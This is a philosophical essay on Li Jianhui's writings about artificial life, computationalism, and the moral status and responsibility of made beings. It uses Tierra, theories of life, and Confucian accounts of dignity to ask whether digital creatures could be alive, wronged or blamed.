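# Li Jianhui on Artificial Life, Moral Status and Machine Responsibility

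## Li Jianhui's work and the questions it raises

Li Jianhui (李建会, born 1964) is a philosopher of science at Beijing Normal University who writes on biology, computation and the mind. Much of his early work concerns artificial life, a field that uses software, robots or chemicals to build systems that behave like living things. Li holds that some of these systems could be alive in the full sense, not just models of life. If he is right, people may one day have moral obligations to creatures they have made. This also raises the question of whether such creatures could have obligations in return, or be blamed for harm they do. Li published questions of this kind in 2003. Any answers he has given came much later, mostly in papers co-written with Xia Yonghong.

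### From artificial life to the mind

According to his Beijing Normal University faculty page, *LI Jianhui*, Li studied philosophy at Jilin University from 1983 to 1987, moved to Beijing Normal as a graduate student, and joined its philosophy department as a lecturer in 1992. He was an associate professor when he began a doctorate at Peking University in 1999. He spent a winter at Harvard during the doctorate, finished it in 2002, and became a full professor in 2005. He also spent time at Wisconsin-Madison, Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and Utrecht.

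Li focused on artificial life as a doctoral student. The field dates from September 1987, when the American computer scientist Chris Langton brought together more than 160 researchers with backing from the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico for the study of complex systems. Li published two introductory essays on the field in 2001 and then, late in 2002, two papers that each defended a thesis. One was "On the Possibility of Strong Artificial Life". Strong artificial life is the claim that some artificial systems are, or will be, genuinely alive. The other was *论数字生命的实在论地位* (2002), which the university's list gives in English as "The Ontological Status of Digital Life". It is about whether a creature made of code is as real as one made of cells. In *生命是什么?* (2003) ("What Is Life?"), Li reviewed why life is hard to define and argued for defining it in terms of information.

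Li's book *Towards Computationalism* followed in 2004. In an English summary, *Philosophy of Artificial Life* (2006), he describes the book as the first systematic one on its subject and explains how he arrived at computationalism. Researchers in artificial life treat life as a kind of computation, and Li found the same idea in DNA computing, in computational biology and, applied to intelligence, in AI. From there he came to the view that algorithmic rules make up the whole world and that the universe is, in some sense, one huge computing system. He worked on this view for more than a decade, publishing *Digital Genesis* with Zhang Jiang in 2006, *Computationalism: A New View of World* in 2012, and *Computationalism and Its Main Difficulties* in 2016.

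The last of those titles suggests that the objections had begun to matter. In *宇宙是一个计算机吗?* ("Is the Universe a Computer?"), Li and Xia (2018) conceded that the early version of the doctrine, built on Alan Turing's model of a computer, had drawn heavy criticism from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Gualtiero Piccinini. They looked for a better defence in the work of Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, who starts from information processing in nature rather than from Turing's machine. By then Li was also writing about the mind, publishing a book on formal models of it in 2017 and another, with the English title *Transcranial Theory of Cognition*, in 2018.

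Li has also written on bioethics and the ethics of science, mostly about how science affects people. His early papers cover human cloning (2005), the case of Hwang Woo-suk, the South Korean stem-cell researcher who fabricated results (2006), and human dignity (2008). With a co-author, he later published Confucian accounts of dignity in death (2016) and in birth (2018). A Ministry of Education grant from 2006 had the topic "Contemporary Science from the Perspective of Ethics", and in 2013 Li published *Companion with Goodness: Ethical Problems of Contemporary Sciences* (与善同行).

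### Li on the ethics of made beings

Li first connects artificial life with ethics in a survey, *人工生命对哲学的挑战* (2003) ("Philosophical Challenge of Artificial Life"), which sorts the field's philosophical problems into six groups. Five of them have little to do with right and wrong. These include questions about whether Tierra, Tom Ray's world of digital organisms, contains real life or a simulation of it; whether intelligence depends on life; whether an experiment inside a computer is a scientific experiment; and whether the field is a science. Li also asks whether the field's texts carry traces of sexism, given that nearly all its researchers were men.

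The ethical group takes up only a few lines. Li begins with security, arguing that we need ethical and legal rules about destructive programs that can evolve, because they might spread across the network and ruin computers around the world. He then asks what we would owe, ethically and legally, to artificial life that has sensation and intelligence, whether we may destroy it, and what it would owe us. He leaves all three questions open, which is reasonable in a survey, but says philosophers should not put such questions off, because curiosity, commerce and the military will produce more advanced artificial life whether people like it or not.

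Three years later, in *数字生命的哲学思考* (2006) ("Philosophical Reflections on Digital Life"), he listed the main philosophical questions again, and this time the ethical one was whether we bear ethical and legal responsibility for making digital life. This question is narrower than it looks, because much about the duties of makers can be settled without deciding whether the thing made has any claims of its own. For example, somebody who releases a computer virus is responsible for making it, even though nobody thinks the virus has been wronged.

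Li seems not to have pursued the subject after that. The Beijing Normal University page lists 13 books and 39 papers, the latest from 2018, and none has a title about moral agents, robots or machine ethics. The closest are essays on behaviour-based AI, which builds intelligence from simple links between sensing and acting. One of them, *人工智能的新範式* ("The New Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence"), appeared in a Hong Kong journal in 2003. Two short profiles are consistent with this. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists applied ethics among Li's interests but not among Li's specialisations. *LI Jianhui, Professor*, a 2024 profile from Beijing Normal–Hong Kong Baptist University (BNBU), where Li became academic registrar in 2016, lists cognitive science, mind, biology and the social study of science, but not ethics.

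But the list is incomplete. According to the same BNBU profile, Li has more than 60 papers. The list omits the 2006 paper on digital life and several joint papers with Xia Yonghong of South China Normal University, and the joint papers change the impression it gives of Li's work. Another BNBU profile, *Prof. Jianhui Li*, does name the ethics of technology as one of Li's main areas.

The joint paper closest to the questions of 2003 is Xia and Li (2018), in *后奇点时代* ("The Post-Singularity Era"), which lists "machine ethics" and "robot rights" among its keywords. The singularity is the supposed moment at which machine intelligence escapes human control or comprehension. Xia and Li separate two fears about what comes after it. If machines surpass people, human dignity may suffer, and there is also a moral risk that people may mistreat the machines. If machines replace people, human survival is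 at stake. They argue that none of this is likely until there is 生成人工智能. In 2018 this phrase almost certainly meant enactive AI, from the theory that a mind develops through a living body's active engagement with its surroundings, though a Chinese reader today would take it to mean generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Mao and Li (2022), in *人工智能中符号奠基问题的几种解决策略*, a paper on how the symbols in a computer could come to mean anything, use the matching term 生成主义 for the approach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which is unrelated to chatbots. Xia and Li conclude that until enactive AI arrives, the real danger lies in the decisions that AI systems make.

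In a companion piece, *后奇点时代的人工智能与人类的尊严* ("Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity in the Post-Singularity Era"), Li and Xia (2019) argue that AI will not replace people as long as no AI produces and maintains itself, as a cell does, and none has a living body. They also argue that people need not feel diminished by very capable machines. They regard AI as an extension of its human makers, so the cleverer it gets, the more it proves that human beings can improve themselves, and the more dignity they have. This argument is consistent with Li's other papers on dignity, but it fits oddly with the worry about mistreatment, because an extension of somebody else does not have claims of its own. Perhaps the two are compatible if a machine stops being an extension once it maintains itself, but Li and Xia do not say this.

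The part of the 2018 argument about capability has aged, because machines now outdo people at much of the work that counted as distinctively intellectual when Xia and Li wrote. The part about mistreatment has held up better, because it depends on how a system is organised and so isn't affected by higher test scores.

*人工智能医学诊断系统的道德责任研究* ("A Study of Moral Responsibility for AI Medical Diagnosis Systems"; Xia and Li, 2020) addresses the responsibility gap, which arises when an AI system contributes to a patient's injury but no one answers for it because everyone involved seems to have behaved properly. Xia and Li assign responsibility to people. Some are responsible for what they did wrong and others for neglecting the duties of their role. Where neither applies, the participants jointly bear the consequences of bad luck. Xia and Li name designers, data labellers, regulators and users as candidates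 for neglect, but not the diagnostic system.

*人工智能会获得创造力吗?* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Acquire Creativity?"; Li and Xia, 2020) argues that AI can have a weak form of creativity but not the strong form, because it lacks norms of its own. Li and Xia therefore expect machines to produce variations while people mainly do the work that involves norms. A being without norms of its own would also be a poor candidate for blame, but Li and Xia are discussing creativity and do not draw that conclusion.

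It is hard to tell how much of this is Li's. Xia is first author of the 2018 paper on robot rights and the 2020 paper on medical AI, and Li is first author of the papers on dignity and creativity. None of the four has "moral agent" in its title. Other people's work could also be mistaken for Li's because their names are similar. *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* (2024) is by Li Jianhua, and *On the Moral Status of Artificial Cognition to Natural Cognition*, which ranks artificial minds by their level of consciousness, is by Jianhua Xie of Taiyuan Normal University.

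### Is it alive, can we wrong it, can we blame it?

Li's 2003 questions mix issues that moral philosophers now distinguish, mainly by using three terms. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake, and not merely because somebody owns it or is fond of it.

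An infant is the usual example of a moral patient that is not a moral agent. A three-month-old baby has moral status, so anyone who hurts it wrongs the baby and not only the parents. But the baby is not to blame for crying at night. Most adults are both agents and patients. A violin is neither, so anyone who smashes one wrongs the owner rather than the violin.

Chinese writers on robots also distinguish moral agents from moral patients. Yang (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The Continuing Expansion of the Scope of Moral Concern"), credits environmental ethics with this distinction, which let philosophers count animals and other natural things as patients without expecting them to act morally. Yang says robot ethics adds artefacts to the patients and socially capable robots to the agents, and presents this as the next step in a long history of moral progress through widening concern. Moral concern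 has widened, but that doesn't show that robots should be included. European courts once tried pigs for killing children, and few people now regret that the category of agents has since narrowed to exclude them.

The word "agent" needs careful reading in Li's work. Li and Xia's paper on the computing universe ends by describing nature as a network of agents that exchange information at every level of organisation. Calling something an agent in this broad sense implies nothing about guilt.

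Li's work raises three questions about any given thing, which are whether it is alive, whether we can wrong it, and whether we can blame it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Bacteria are alive, but hardly anyone thinks we wrong them by washing our hands. Infants are alive and can be wronged, but they can't be blamed. Whether we could wrong something that isn't alive, such as a robot with feelings, is disputed, and Li's early work on the nature of life might matter least in that case.

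In the 2003 survey, Li asks what we would owe to artificial creatures with sensation and intelligence, and whether we may destroy them. He does not say that being alive would be enough for us to owe them anything. Someone could therefore accept everything in the 2002 papers, agree that Tierra's programs are alive, and still see nothing wrong with switching off the computer. Li also asks what the creatures would owe us. Sensation is not enough for that, since an infant has sensation but owes nobody anything. A creature with duties to us would have to be able to understand a duty and fail to fulfil it.

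The later papers with Xia complicate this. In them, the risk that people will mistreat machines arises only with enactive AI, and the prospect of replacement arises only with machines that sustain themselves or have living bodies. Life, or something very like it, is again a condition. This may not be the same notion of life that Li defended in 2002 and 2003, when he defined it by information and a program running on somebody else's hardware could qualify.

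## Whether a made thing can be alive

Li's case for artificial life starts from the idea that living things are alive because of their organisation, and that their material is secondary. If that is right, a program could be alive. Li presented the idea to general readers in *人工生命：走向新的創世紀* (2001) ("Artificial Life: Toward a New Genesis"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. His main example is Tierra, a program whose author declared its inhabitants to be alive.

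### Form rather than matter

Li begins with the mathematics behind the field. In the early 1950s Alan Turing showed that fairly simple chemical processes can produce new order in uniform tissue, and John von Neumann proved that a machine could in principle reproduce itself. In 1970 John Conway wrote the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few rules about their neighbours. Given the right starting pattern, it can compute anything a computer can. Chris Langton later used a single number, λ, to describe how active an automaton is. The grid settles into one fixed pattern when λ is small and becomes disordered when λ is large. Langton found repeating cycles and lasting local structures at intermediate values, and he guessed that life and intelligence begin there, at what he called the edge of chaos.

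Li takes seven ideas from Langton and the Danish theorist Claus Emmeche. Several are advice on method, such as building lifelike behaviour instead of dissecting organisms, and writing rules for many small parts that all run at once. Another is that biology should cover life as it could be, not only the carbon-and-water life on Earth. The most important one here is that the essence of life is the form of a process. Li grants that life always needs some matter, but he thinks people can abstract the logic that controls a living thing, and that whoever gets the same logic working in another material has made another kind of life. In a second essay of 2001, he describes the field's goal as finding principles of living systems that do not depend on any particular material.

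Emergence occurs when a whole system shows patterns that the rules for its parts do not specify. Simulated birds may wheel together as a flock, for example, although none of their rules refers to a flock. Li makes the stronger claim that nobody can derive the behaviour of an artificial-life system from its simple rules. That can't be quite right, since a computer derives the behaviour by following the rules, but usually nobody foresaw it.

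According to Li, Langton was careful not to call anything the field had built really alive. But he believed that if life is only a matter of organisation, real artificial life would arrive some day, perhaps soon. Thomas Ray, a rainforest biologist at the University of Delaware, thought he had already made some.

### What happened in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a block of computer memory, which he calls the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. He put one program into it, the 80-instruction "ancestor", which can only copy itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, claims a free block of that length, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Then the copy starts running too.

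Tierra deliberately introduces copying errors, flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips a bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and instructions occasionally misfire, for example adding two instead of one. Programs take turns receiving a slice of processor time, which serves as their energy, while memory serves as their living space. Programs that reproduce more efficiently leave more descendants.

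After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs fill 80% of the soup, and a routine called the reaper starts killing them by freeing the memory of whichever program is at the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward, so old and defective programs tend to die. Ray told *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, that without the reaper "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born".

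Parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions. A single flipped bit is enough to make one. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the marker for its copying routine, and flipping a bit there turns it into the marker for the program's end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring have no copying routine. They can still reproduce near a program that has one, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them run each other's code.

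Some programs then evolved resistance to the parasites. When Ray placed one of these parasites between two programs of a resistant 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then died out. A 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. Other programs evolved to capture a parasite's processor and make it copy them instead, which drove the parasites extinct. Later there were 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only when packed together with their own kind, and 27-instruction cheats that got in between them. Ray had written none of these behaviours into the ancestor. He also found that parasites could preserve variety. When he left 20 sizes of host to compete for 30 million instructions, eight survived, but when he added a parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

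One run gives a good example of emergence. Some programs that had lost their end marker found their length by measuring from their beginning to a marker in their middle and doubling the distance. Ray borrows the theorist Peter Cariani's test, by which a system shows emergence when it stops behaving as an observer's model of it predicts. Under this test, emergence depends partly on the observer, which bears on a question Li raises but does not answer in his 2003 survey, whether emergence is objective or subjective.

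Li retells Tierra's history fairly well but gets one number wrong. He writes that Tierra contained organisms of 366 sizes after 526萬 (5.26 million) instructions, and that 1,180 sizes had appeared after 2.56 billion. Ray's paper gives the same later figure but puts the earlier one at 526 million instructions. Li probably used the wrong unit, since 萬 means ten thousand and 526 million would be 5.26億. He also says that the variety took hours to appear, which fits Ray's number better than his own. Ray's larger machines ran about a million instructions a minute, so 526 million would take nearly nine hours and 5.26 million about five minutes.

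A second mistake affects the picture more. The figure of 366 counts every size that ever appeared, and only 93 of those sizes reached even five individuals. Ray says that about a dozen sizes coexist in a mature soup. If all 366 had existed at once, the soup would have had room for hardly more than one or two of each. The figure of 1,180 also comes from a separate, longer run, though Li presents it as a continuation of the same one.

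Li likens the result to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and says nearly every feature of natural evolution appeared in Tierra. Ray was aiming for such an explosion, but he describes Tierra as "still falling far short." He compares it instead to the RNA world, a supposed early stage of life in which the same molecules carried genes and catalyzed chemical reactions.

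### The argument for strong artificial life

Tierra shows that evolution can happen in a computer. Whether anything in it is alive is a further question. The case for strong artificial life that runs through Li's writings has three premises:

1. Life is a kind of organisation.
2. A program can have that organisation.
3. Running the program produces the organisation itself, and not just a description of it.

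It follows that some programs, while they run, are alive.

Li accepts the conclusion, though this is clear only when two of his texts are read together. In the summary of his 2004 book, he says that anyone who understands life in terms of information would support strong artificial life. That claim is conditional, but he had already argued in "What Is Life?" for defining life by information, after comparing definitions based on what living things are made of with definitions based on what they do. Li also supports the third premise in the summary, writing that if we consider the processes inside the computer, the reality of digital life is "indubitable", and its world has the same ontological status as ours. He adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not rule digital life out.

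This doesn't commit him to saying that Tierra's programs are alive, because strong artificial life also covers systems that nobody has built yet. The boldest claims in the 2001 essay are other people's. Ray says that creating life is rather easy, and the physicist Doyne Farmer imagines conscious successors looking back on their creation as our greatest achievement. Li himself predicts that the field will certainly make major breakthroughs this century, and he calls Farmer more optimistic than many people would be.

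### Is a simulated organism an organism?

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee attacked the third premise in the proceedings of the field's first workshop. He argued that a simulation consists of symbols that stand for something else, whereas a realisation does the thing itself. More detail makes a simulation more accurate but never turns it into a realisation, so a simulated fire burns nothing even if its physics is accurate.

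Part of this objection doesn't apply to Tierra. Computers really do copy code, and if a program has 50 descendants, then 50 blocks of memory hold its code whether or not anyone interprets them. Ray also wasn't imitating any particular organism. He wrote that he wanted "to synthesize rather than simulate life". But he worried that evolving code might escape and spread like a virus, so he ran Tierra on a virtual computer. He explained that on the real one, such creatures would be "nothing more than data", no more of a threat than a word-processor file. It is hard to be reassured by that and also believe that the creatures are alive, unless some data can be alive.

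Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, considers four answers to what a digital organism would be: pure information, a piece of hardware, a physical process in the computer, or an inhabitant of a separate artificial world. Olson rules out pure information and argues that the process answer amounts to the hardware one. Olson also thinks that appealing to a separate world makes strong artificial life either absurd or uninteresting. This leaves the claim that a programmer can literally bring pieces of a computer to life.

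Li relies on two of the answers that Olson criticises, the processes inside the computer and the independent virtual world. He would probably do best to drop the virtual world and accept that the hardware is what is alive. Since he grants that life always needs matter, he can say that a patch of memory is alive while it carries the right activity, much as a stretch of water is a wave while the wave passes through it. This sounds odd but isn't obviously false, and it makes the third premise a claim about a physical machine, where the argument is strongest.

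The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished organisation from computation in "Learning from Functionalism", an essay Li cites in the 2003 survey. The essay compares artificial life with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Functionalists hold that different materials can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Sober warned that this does not make the job a computation. Corkscrews can be made of steel or plastic, but a program cannot pull a cork by itself. If being alive involves acting on the surroundings, such as by taking in food, a program could match an organism's internal pattern and still lack the organisation that life requires.

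Li closes the gap with his computationalism, which makes life a computation. Extending the view to the whole universe doesn't help much, because if everything computes, so do stones, and Li still has to say which computations are alive. A simulated fire would also still not be hot. Li has kept the functionalist part of the view, at least about the mind. In *“同而不同”* ("The Same but Different"), Yang Yu and Li (2022) conclude that we should continue to accept that multiple realisation is widespread. Sober could agree with that and still reject strong artificial life.

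Others reject the first premise. Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, deny that form and function are independent of matter and that anything other than a biological organism can be alive. Wang Huaping, in *从可朽计算看心灵上传* ("Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation"), similarly argues that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in a particular physical system, so nobody can extract it by copying an abstract structure. To extend this argument to life, one would have to say what living matter does that a computer does not.

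Margaret Boden, who edited the anthology from which Li quotes Langton, argued that a living thing must metabolise. In "Is Metabolism Necessary?" (1999) she separated three senses of metabolism. In the first, a thing only needs energy, as any computer does. In the second, it manages its own energy budget. In the third, it uses that budget to build and maintain its own body. Boden held that life requires the third, and concluded that purely virtual creatures are not alive.

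This seems the most damaging objection to Tierra. The programs there get processor time, which Ray likens to energy, but they do not use it to hold themselves together. When the reaper kills a program, its code stays in the soup until something overwrites it, and a passing parasite may still run it, whereas a dead bacterium falls apart. A living thing need not metabolise at every moment, since dormant seeds do very little for years, but a seed can start again and build a plant. Li's 2003 survey lists metabolism among the processes that might be the essence of life, along with self-replication, responsiveness and evolution. By 2019 Li and Xia Yonghong were citing AI's lack of self-production and self-maintenance as a reason why it would not replace people.

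Boden's objection leaves open whether people could make life from chemicals. The 2003 survey mentions this route only briefly, noting that such work often starts from existing organisms and that some people don't count it as artificial life. An assembled cell that fed and repaired itself would meet Boden's condition, and nobody could dismiss it as a simulation. But it would be much weaker evidence for Li's thesis that the material doesn't matter.

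### Which definition of life?

Ray acknowledges that he is choosing a definition and doubts that everyone will agree with it. He counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. He therefore excludes computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not evolve, whereas Li's 2004 survey of digital life includes them among its models. Ray's definition is also hard to apply to some of his own creatures, such as the 45-instruction parasite, which cannot replicate alone. Mules raise the same problem, since they are alive but cannot reproduce.

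Bedau, in *What is Life?*, notes that biologists have no precise definition of life and that many see no need for one in their research. In *Four Puzzles about Life* (1998), he proposes judging theories of life by how well they explain living things rather than by whether they fit our existing concept. His own theory is that life is supple adaptation, the ability of an evolving system to keep finding new solutions as its circumstances change.

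Li discussed this theory in *评生命的“灵活适应说”* ("On the 'Supple Adaptation' Theory of Life", 2003). In the abstract, he complains that biologists now find the nature of life too philosophical a question and philosophers find it too scientific, so both neglect it. Li had argued for the informational definition only a month earlier, which suggests that he did not think supple adaptation was enough.

The choice affects what in Tierra could be alive. For Bedau, the primary living thing is the evolving system, and individuals, including mules and parasites, count as alive because of their place in it. On this view, the soup as a whole has a better claim to life than any single program, including the ancestor, which would not be alive at all if it were alone in a computer that never made copying errors.

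## What would give artificial life a moral claim

In 2001 Li wrote that artificial life challenges our most basic moral views as well as biology. One test is Tierra's reaper, which deletes programs for as long as the computer runs. By Ray's definition, those programs are alive. If ending a life always wrongs whatever was living it, then Ray, who wrote the reaper, has wronged an enormous number of programs. Hardly anyone believes this, but there are several reasons not to, and they have different consequences for more sophisticated creatures.

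If the primary living thing is the whole evolving soup, as Bedau's theory holds, then the reaper does not kill it. The reaper keeps the soup going, much as the death of old cells keeps a body going. But switching off the computer would end the soup, so we would still have to ask whether the person who does that acts wrongly.

### Is being alive enough?

Some philosophers think that being alive is enough to give something a moral claim. Yang Tongjin traces the view to Albert Schweitzer, who held that good consists in preserving and promoting life, and evil in hindering or destroying it. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor turned this into duties not to harm living things, interfere with them or betray their trust, and to make amends for wronging them, though other duties can outweigh these. Taylor's view is plausible for plants, since a plant does better with water and sunlight even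 if it feels nothing.

A Tierra program may have a good of its own in the same sense. A mutation that ruins its copying routine seems bad for it, roughly as blight is bad for wheat. One could object that a broken thermostat is also doing badly, yet nobody owes thermostats anything. The usual answer is that a thermostat's purpose belongs to the people who use it. That answer weakens the claim of Tierra's first program, which Ray wrote to copy itself, but it weakens the parasites' claim less, because nobody designed them. So if life alone gives a moral claim, the evolved programs have a stronger claim than their ancestor.

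Bacteria are a harder case because, as Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) concede in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, people do not worry about killing them with antibiotics. They ask us to imagine finding microbes on another planet, which we would not destroy so casually. Perhaps we would spare them only for their scientific use, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think it reasonable to say that the microbes would also matter for their own sake. If they would matter because the universe would lose something unique, complex and remarkable without them, some artificial life might matter for the same reason.

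This example shows only that we value the survival of a kind. Few people would mind a scientist killing a microbe in a test tube if the planet held trillions of identical ones, but people would mind if it were the last one. We would also mind somebody burning the only copy of a play, though burning it does not wrong the play. The reaper deletes one program at a time, and the kind often survives because identical programs are running elsewhere.

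Witkowski and Schwitzgebel accept that an individual piece of software may be less valuable because people can copy it. The idea troubles them, since somebody might then treat people with common skills as replaceable. But a person's death ends that person's experiences, even if others can do the same job. If this reply is right, a moral claim depends mostly on experience and little on being alive.

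### Could the reaper hurt anything?

In 2003, Li asked about creatures that have sensation as well as life. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel distinguish consciousness (having any experience at all) from sentience in the narrow sense (the capacity for pleasure and pain). Utilitarians usually care about sentience. On a simple version of their view, if a dog can suffer half as much as a person, its interests get half the weight, and if an oyster feels nothing, its interests get none.

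Tierra's programs are very unlikely to feel anything. The ancestor only measures and copies itself. It doesn't track its place in the reaper's queue, so it can't dread being deleted. Panpsychists, who think consciousness exists almost everywhere, might still allow it some faint experience. In that case, as Witkowski and Schwitzgebel point out, consciousness can't be enough for high moral status unless very simple things have high moral status too.

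It is less clear that a being must be able to suffer to have a moral claim. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a character like Spock from *Star Trek*, who sees, thinks and makes rational decisions but feels no pleasure or pain. Many people would think it wrong to kill him, but someone who thinks that only suffering counts has to say that death is not bad for him. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel find the case especially relevant to machines, because engineers might build a conscious system without the parts that make experiences pleasant or unpleasant.

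Either way, moral status under this test doesn't depend on being alive. A robot that felt real pain would have a moral claim on us even if it failed Boden's metabolism test for life, and a synthetic bacterium that passed Boden's test would probably have none. But it is hard to know which systems feel, because theories of consciousness disagree so widely that today's machines could be conscious under some of them and no possible machine could be under others.

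Witkowski and Schwitzgebel therefore recommend a policy that Schwitzgebel proposed with Mara Garza in 2015, under which engineers should not build an AI if it would be unclear whether it deserved the same kind of moral consideration as a human being. But theories differ so much that the moral status of almost any advanced system might be unclear, and a strict version of the policy could stop much useful work to prevent a wrong that may never occur. The policy seems easier to defend for machines deliberately built to resemble people, since their makers could usually build something less humanlike instead.

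### Dignity and moral potential

Li's papers on dignity suggest a third ground, although he wrote them about human beings. In "Human Dignity and Bioethics" (2008), he replied to the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who had called dignity a useless concept that others, such as respect for autonomy, could replace without loss. Li disagreed, saying the task of bioethics is to respect and protect human dignity at a time of very advanced life science. If Macklin were right, a machine with enough autonomy would have everything that mattered about dignity, but since Li rejects her view, he needs another account of what dignity rests on.

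Li Jianhui later developed a Confucian theory of dignity with Li Yaming, a medical ethicist at Capital Medical University in Beijing. They wrote on death and birth with dignity for *Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics*, and set out the theory in Chinese in *儒家視角下的死亡的尊嚴* (2016) ("Dignity in Death from a Confucian Perspective"). They distinguish universal dignity, which every human being has, from personal dignity, which people gain by acting well and lose by acting badly.

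Universal dignity rests on the moral potential that people have from birth. The ancient philosopher Mencius found the beginnings of virtue in compassion, shame, deference and a sense of right and wrong, and said that people have these just as they have four limbs. Some people develop this potential and others waste it, but everyone has universal dignity that others must respect.

Li and Li Yaming also quote a ranking from Xunzi, a later Confucian. Water and fire have *qi*, or vital energy, but no life. Plants have life but no awareness, and animals have awareness but no sense of what is right. Human beings have all four, which for Xunzi makes them the most precious things in the world. Tierra's programs would rank no higher than plants, even if Li is entirely right about strong artificial life.

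Biological life alone carries little weight in this theory. Li and Li Yaming describe it as a means to a moral life and say that a person may give it up for the sake of what is right. But they do not think that suffering by itself is a reason to die. Their example is the historian Sima Qian, who endured castration instead of execution so that he could finish his history.

The 2016 paper is about dying patients, so we can only infer from it whether an artificial being could have universal dignity. Li and Li Yaming say that moral potential is the source of universal dignity, but also that belonging to humanity is enough to have it. Nearly everyone who meets one of these conditions also meets the other. An exception is a child born with brain damage too severe for compassion or shame to develop, who is human but lacks moral potential. If somebody built a machine that could develop compassion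 and shame, it would have moral potential without being human.

If dignity depends on the potential, the machine has universal dignity and the child's becomes doubtful. If it depends on belonging to humanity, the child keeps its dignity and the machine has none, but then the potential no longer explains why people have dignity. Li and Li Yaming would presumably defend the child's dignity, since they call the potential an inherent property of human biological life. This is harder for Li because he held in earlier work that the material does not matter to being alive, so he needs a reason why it should matter to moral potential.

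Tierra's programs do not qualify on either reading. Their remote descendants might conceivably become moral beings, as those of the first bacteria on Earth did, but the potential has to belong to the individual.

The theory may still support a moral claim for a machine that suffers but has no moral potential. Li and Li Yaming treat compassion as the root of Confucian ethics, and they quote the Tang dynasty physician Sun Simiao, who wanted doctors to feel their patients' suffering as their own. They use this to argue that a doctor may not ignore a dying patient's pain. But compassion responds to suffering, and a creature can suffer without having dignity.

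### What makers owe

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel argue that the maker of a being with moral status owes it more than a stranger would, because the maker is responsible for its existence and has put it in a vulnerable and dependent position without its consent. They compare this with what parents owe a child and what owners owe a pet, though they expect the details to differ. These extra duties apply only to something that already has moral status, so if Tierra's programs have none, Ray owes them nothing as their maker.

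A creature can have a claim to go on living even if it owes its existence to the thing that kills it. Without the reaper, there would have been no room for most of Tierra's programs. If they had feelings and their short lives were good, one might object that they can't complain about this arrangement, since it would be hard to find anyone it had made worse off. But parents who had a child only because they planned to kill it at ten would still not be entitled to kill it, because the child, once it exists, has its own claim to go on living. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also deny that owing our existence to somebody lowers our status. The objection has more force against complaints about design, since a maker who gives a creature a short natural lifespan does not later have to kill it.

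Yang reaches obligations to robots by another route. The robots in question are mostly future ones that look, talk and reason like adults, such as Ava in the film *Ex Machina*. Yang gives four arguments from robot ethics for counting them as moral patients:

- People who abuse robots will get used to cruelty and treat other people worse. Aquinas and Kant said the same about animals.
- Abusing a robot that has served you damages your own humanity. Kant thought this of an owner who kills a faithful dog once it is too old to work.
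- We know other people's minds only through their behaviour, so we should treat a robot that behaves like a person as we would treat a person.
- People will live alongside robots, including sex robots. If owners can ignore consent, the community they share with robots will come to tolerate rape.

The first two arguments and the last are about people. They may show that a man who beats a robot does wrong, but they would show the same if he beat a very lifelike doll, so they do not establish that the robot is a moral patient. They don't apply to the reaper, since deleting a block of memory is unlikely to make anyone crueller.

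Only the argument from behaviour concerns the robot itself. Yang reports an objection from Gan Shaoping and others that robots merely run their programs and do not understand the moral principles they follow. Yang answers that we also judge companies by what they do, although a company has no nervous system and can't feel anything. This is a reasonable answer to whether we should hold robots to moral rules, but it is a weak defence of robots as moral patients, because nobody thinks that dissolving a company hurts the company.

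### Where to stop

In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that its researchers had synthesised a bacterium's DNA and put it into another bacterium, which then began to reproduce. The press called the result Synthia. Liu Xiaofeng (2012), in *以儒家視角探討生命的本質* ("The Nature of Life from a Confucian Perspective"), reviews definitions of life, several from Li's 2006 book on the philosophy of the life sciences, and finds that Synthia meets the biological standard. But Liu concludes that a Confucian would not call it life or support the technology, because it is a human product that goes against the natural order.

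This is not convincing. Liu also quotes Xunzi's advice to master what heaven has ordained and use it, which could just as well support synthetic biology. Synthia could not have divided if its makers had broken any law of nature. Liu reports a better view from Yin Zhengkun of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, who compares making such simple organisms to making organic compounds. Yin argues that they are so far from having feelings that they disturb human ethics much less than a cloned person would.

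The comparison with cloning shows how moral status can set a limit on making life. Gan Shaoping, in *克隆人：不可逾越的伦理禁区* ("Human Cloning: An Insurmountable Ethical Forbidden Zone"), argues for an absolute limit partly because cloning would violate the clone's rights, including by making that person less unique. He may be wrong about uniqueness, since clones would presumably be as distinct as identical twins, but his objection is made on behalf of the being created, which nobody can do for a bacterium. The reasons for caution about synthetic bacteria are mainly about safety, since they might evolve or pass their genes to other organisms, or somebody might use the same methods to make a weapon.

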